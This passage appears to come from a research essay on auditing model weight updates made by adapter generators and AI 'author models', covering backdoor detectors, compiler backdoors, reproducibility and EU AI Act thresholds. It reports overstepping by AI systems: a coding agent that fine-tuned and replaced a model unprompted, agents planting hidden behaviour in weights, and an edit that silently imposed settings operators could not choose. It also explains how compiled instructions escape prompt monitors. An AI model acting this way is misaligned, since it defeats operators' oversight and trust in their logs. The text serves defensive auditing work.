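The detectors may not transfer, for practical reasons. The backdoor detector needs all four attention matrices, and Text-to-LoRA changes only two. Paul's detector uses those two, also at rank 8, so it could at least process a Text-to-LoRA adapter after recalibration for the right base model.

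A deeper problem is that SHINE's adapters are about 25 times as large as adapters fine-tuned on the same text, and nearly all point the same way. They would fall far outside the range of examples used to calibrate a detector on fine-tuned adapters. The detector would probably classify almost all of them the same way, regardless of the document's content, though subtracting the average adapter first might help. Paul's result with directly written adapters suggests that the detector could mistake harmful adapters for safe ones, but those adapters were broken, unlike a generator's.

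His other result suggests calibrating a separate detector for each generator. This should take little compute. Producing the 500 examples for one backdoor detector by fine-tuning takes 500 training runs, while a generator can produce an adapter in a second or less. A developer could generate adapters from several hundred harmless texts and several hundred that ask for harmful behaviour, then test whether any measurement separates the two groups.

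The same speed would help to train an interpreter, since each adapter comes with a source text that could serve as its description. But the source text states only what the update was supposed to do. An interpreter trained on these pairs would be rewarded for repeating that text and wouldn't learn to report side effects such as a lost refusal. To learn to report them, it would need descriptions of how each adapted model actually behaved, and somebody would have to run the models to write those descriptions.

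## The source text as a record of the change

Reading the weights rarely shows what an update does, so a reviewer might prefer to check the source text. Approving the text amounts to approving the change if three premises hold. First, people can read the text and keep every version of it. Second, the compiler, meaning the weight generator or the author model, produces an update that does what the text describes and nothing else. Third, anyone with the text and the compiler can produce the same update again, which would confirm that the weights in use came from the text on file.

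The claim about reading and storing text is the easiest to defend. An ordinary version-control system can show who changed which sentence and when. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can also store a compiled Program-as-Weights file, but comparing two versions of that file would show only that the numbers differ. To tie a text to its weights, a developer can record a digest of the weights, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) does this for networks that a language model wrote. It also records predictions made in advance, so a reviewer can compare them with the results.

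People may expect different outputs from a text even when they find it clear. In Zhang and colleagues' human check of FuzzyBench, people judged 98 of the 100 specifications unambiguous, but eight of their answers differed from the reference. At least six of those eight answers were therefore for specifications that had seemed clear.

### Cases that the text leaves open

A short text cannot settle every case, and the compiler fills the gaps from its own training. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) gives an example from a repeat of the MIT experiments with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude received the weights of a small network that was supposed to land a simulated spacecraft but only made it hover. Claude had to diagnose the fault and edit the weights in one reply, without testing the result.

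All five of Claude's edits disconnected the trained units and rebuilt a landing program that comes with the simulator. The prompt contained only a one-line reference to that program, so Claude must have recalled the rest. The edits worked fairly well, but someone who approved a request to repair the network would have received a different controller.

In another task, a car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. Four of Claude's five edits made the car start by reversing, though the request did not mention the opening move. Claude described this as a good opening, but it added about 11 steps on average and caused the only failure in 1,024 attempts.

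Every way of specifying a change leaves cases open, but text is the easiest to amend. A reviewer who notices a gap can add a sentence and recompile, while a developer who fine-tunes has to write new examples and train again. A sentence can also cover cases that nobody has examples of, as Lehmann's games showed. But this advantage applies only to gaps the reviewer notices, and finding them usually means running the updated model.

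An industrial example suggests that engineers already work this way. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes a language-model agent that edits the weights of a large recommender system. Engineers state the goals and constraints in plain language, and the agent evaluated more than 2,000 possible edits. It measures large effects again on separate days of data and discards edits whose effects change direction. The engineers then choose candidates for live tests and decide which edits to use based on the test results rather than the original instructions.

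### Faults in the compiler

Reviewers also cannot find a fault in the compiler by reading the text. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the classic version of this problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He was discussing an ordinary compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a computer.

Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. One recognizes the source code of the Unix login program and makes the compiled program accept a password that Thompson knows. The other recognizes the source code of the compiler itself and inserts both additions into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete both additions from the compiler's source code. Anyone who compiled that clean code with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler, so reading the source code of either program would not reveal the additions.

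A weight generator can likewise give every adapter a behavior that no source text mentions, even if nobody intends harm, as Doc-to-LoRA's damage to unrelated answers suggests. Unlike Thompson's compiler, weight generators do not compile themselves, but language models often write the data used to train them. A fault in GPT-5.2 could therefore have reached the Program-as-Weights compiler through FuzzyBench, the compiler's training data.

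The remedy for ordinary compilers is independent rebuilding, which David A. Wheeler developed in the 2000s under the name diverse double-compiling. Suppose C is the suspect compiler, S its source code and T a compiler from an unrelated source:

1. T compiles S. The result, C₁, should behave as S prescribes, although its instructions will differ from C's because another compiler produced them.
2. C₁ compiles S, which gives C₂.
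3. C also compiles S, and the reviewer compares the result with C₂.

If C is sound, C and C₁ behave the same way, so they should turn the same source code into identical files. A difference means C does something S does not describe, or the build depends on something else, such as the date. A compromised C would pass the test only if the attacker had also planted a matching fault in T.

The source code of a weight generator is, in effect, its training data, training program and settings. Zhang and colleagues have released FuzzyBench and their code, so an outside group could retrain the compiler. If the group used the same random choices and controlled the hardware well enough, it might reproduce the published weights exactly. A match would show that the weights came from the published data, but not that the data is free of faults.

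Without such control, two training runs give different weights, so an auditor can compare only how the results behave. The auditor could train a second generator, preferably on data from other sources, compile the same texts with both and investigate wherever the adapted models' outputs differ. This would take far more work than reading a text, but one comparison would help with every text compiled later. Nobody appears to have tried this method, and it would miss faults that both generators share and differences that appear only on untested inputs.

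Outsiders cannot rebuild GPT-6 Astra or Claude because their developers do not publish the training data. For author models, it is better to check each output than to trust the compiler. A certificate makes this possible no matter who wrote the weights, but only for networks that follow a formal rule.

A record of approved texts also covers only the changes submitted for approval. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from Irregular, describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task fine-tuned and replaced a model without being told to. Agents have also planted hidden behaviour in models' weights when asked to.

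### Compiling the same text twice

A weight generator should produce the same adapter each time it processes the same text, apart from small rounding differences between chips, if its forward pass involves no random choices. Program-as-Weights adds a source of variation because a language model first writes the pseudo-program and may word it differently each time. Keeping the pseudo-program with the specification removes that variation.

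The compiler's version also matters. Zhang and colleagues criticize online models because providers can update them without notice. A compiled file avoids this problem once it is on the user's computer, but users normally compile by sending their specification to an online service. If the service changes its compiler, the same specification could produce a different function. The text is therefore a complete record only if a copy of the compiler is archived with it.

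The exact version of an author model is much harder to identify. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 under a general name instead of a dated version, and notes that its results describe the model as served on the day it was used. Some runs also produce no weights. Goworek and colleagues got none in five of their nine attempts to make game-playing networks with Opus 5.5.

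Kundu also repeated the best-known MIT experiment, in which Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B to improve its mathematics. The target model, benchmarks and sampling settings were the same, but Claude Opus 5.5 did the editing. Claude also received summaries of the model's activations, which Astra may not have had. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Edit | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
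|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Kundu's measurement) | 6.7 | 11.6 | 22.2 | 0 |
| Astra, 50 forward passes | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 131,072 |
| Claude, 10 passes | 51.4 | 67.4 | 48.9 | 18.5 million |
| Claude, 25 passes | 55.2 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 8,192 |
| Claude, 50 passes | 58.1 | 68.2 | 54.2 | 6,144 |

Astra and Claude both stopped the model from looping, but they did it in different ways. Astra removed an internal direction in two layers. Claude left that direction alone and changed how the model chooses its next token. It made the word "Wait", which filled most of the loops, less likely and the marker that ends the reasoning more likely. It also multiplied the scores of all tokens by a constant s, which has the same effect as changing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T the temperature, the probability of that token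 is

pᵢ = exp(s zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(s zⱼ / T)

This is the formula for an unedited model at temperature T/s. Two of the edits used s = 0.6, so an operator who sets the temperature to 0.6 gets an effective temperature of 0.6/0.6 = 1.0.

The same scaling strengthens the presence penalty, which discourages tokens the model has already used, from the operator's 1.5 to 1.5/0.6 = 2.5. The software that ran the model rejects any presence penalty above 2, so the edited weights imposed a setting that the operator could not have chosen openly. The operator's configuration file would still list 0.6 and 1.5.

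Kundu tested the scaling alone and found that this change in temperature explains about a third of the gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of the gain on IFEval. Someone who approved the objective "better at mathematics" would not have known that they were also approving more random output on every other task.

The text did not determine the size of the edit. In the 10-pass run, a fault in Kundu's software kept Claude from saving changes to the table that links tokens to their scores. Claude got a similar effect by altering eight large matrices elsewhere, so this edit changed about 3,000 times as many weights as the edit in the 50-pass run.

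Rules enforced by software can narrow the choice more reliably than wording can, and a reviewer can check them without interpreting any weights. Hennara and colleagues used such a rule in their experiments with the same two models. Their program rejects changes to the token tables and the final scaling step, so it would have rejected all three of Claude's edits to Qwen in Kundu's study. Their system also stores each edit with a short explanation and the test protocol, then grades the edit on a separate machine.

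A reviewer needs to reproduce the approved edit, which does not require the author model to produce the same result twice. Author models often write a program that makes the edit, and the program can be run again. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026), agents wrote programs that teach image models new classes and work without the agent. Lehmann used another group's code to rebuild 21 of 24 written language models that the group had released. Kundu rebuilt every final edit to Qwen on a server and confirmed that all other parts of the model were bit-for-bit identical to the original.

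Code can also help reviewers check that an update does nothing beyond its intended change. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an agent adds new units to a small language model behind gates that are exactly zero unless the input calls for the new ability. On a sample of encyclopedia text, the edited model computes the same results as the original. Reading the gates in the code gives a reviewer much stronger reason to expect the same on other text than benchmark scores would.

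The editing program is a better record than the request because the program, unlike the request, determines the weights. Logs add the history of the edit. Maier says that Takehi and colleagues released the complete logs of every experiment they reported. Logs are a less complete record of the author model's reasons, because Anthropic's interface gave Kundu only a summary of Claude's reasoning.

### Instructions that no longer appear in the prompt

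Operators often log prompts and replies, and use people or other models to monitor them. Compiling an instruction into the weights keeps it out of these logs. With *vSFT*, for example, someone investigating a harmful action would find nothing in the log about the correction that led to it.

Operators could largely fix this by recording the adapter's digest with every request and keeping a register that links each digest to its source text. The monitor could then look up the text and read it alongside the prompt. This adds almost no overhead, but it works only if the register is complete and accurate. A downloaded adapter may come with the wrong source text or none at all.

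Another reply is that a visible instruction was never proof of what a model would do. *vSFT* found that agents often failed to follow corrections in their prompts, whether or not the corrections were useful. But a prompt log at least shows which words the model received, whereas some of a compiled instruction may be lost before it reaches the model. Zhao and colleagues' adapted model could reproduce only superficial parts of its skill files. A monitor that reads the full text from a register might therefore assume that a safety rule is in force when the adapter has lost it.

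Investigators can still test whether an instruction caused an action by deleting it from the weight generator's source text, recompiling and running the model again. This takes about a second longer than the same test with a prompt. The test becomes much harder after an operator merges several adapters or trains one further, because recompiling a single text no longer gives the weights in use.

### The record that fine-tuning leaves

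Fine-tuning usually leaves evidence in the form of training examples, the settings of the run, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The examples are longer than a source text but more concrete, because they contain the outputs the model learned to produce. A reviewer can search them for a particular word or behaviour, but reading them may not reveal their wider effects, as with the insecure code that made GPT-4o misbehave on other subjects. The settings allow another team to repeat the run. Checkpoints help the developer find when an unwanted behaviour appeared and allow a return to an earlier version. A generator that works in a single pass leaves no intermediate versions to examine.

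| Source of the change | Record to keep | Tests that the record allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weight generator | Source text, copy of the generator, digest of the adapter | Recompile and compare digests; change one sentence and measure the effect |
| Author model | Request, logs, editing program, digest of the weights | Run the program again; confirm which weights changed; disable a part to test the explanation given for it |
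| Fine-tuning | Examples, settings, checkpoints | Search the examples; leave some out and retrain; find when a behaviour appeared |

The strongest point in favour of weight generators is that a reviewer can change one sentence and measure the effect. Compiling is so fast that the reviewer could remove each sentence of a document in turn and test every resulting model, though the testing would take most of the time. Comparing the models would show which sentences matter for the tested behaviours, without the chance differences between fine-tuning runs.

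But this comparison leaves out the generator's own training. To review a compiled update fully, a reviewer therefore needs both the source text and a record of the generator's training, of the kind used to review fine-tuning. The generator's developer would have to supply that record, but only once for all the texts that people compile with it.

### Modified models under the European Commission's guidance

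The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too, with duties limited to the modification. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute, or number of arithmetic operations, used to train the original model.

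Llama-3.1-8B shows how high this threshold is. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is a third of this, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations and would need about 500,000 times as many to reach the threshold. Generating a Text-to-LoRA adapter takes very roughly 10¹¹ operations, less than a trillionth of the threshold, and it is doubtful whether these count as training.

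Counting the generator's own training would not change the outcome. Doc-to-LoRA's generator trained for five days on eight chips. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that is 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1.5% of the threshold for Llama-3.1-8B.

Almost no compiled updates would therefore reach the threshold, but neither would most small fine-tunes. The Commission expected few current modifications to reach it. A high threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, and other duties in the Act, such as those for high-risk systems, do not depend on it.

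Compute, however, is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Small LoRA fine-tunes have made models deceptive or removed their refusals. Astra's edit to Qwen used no training compute, yet it multiplied the model's score on MATH-500 by six. The guidelines call the compute test indicative, so the Commission could still judge such a change by its effect on the model's capabilities. It would need test results from before and after the change, but these rules don't require a company below the threshold to supply them.
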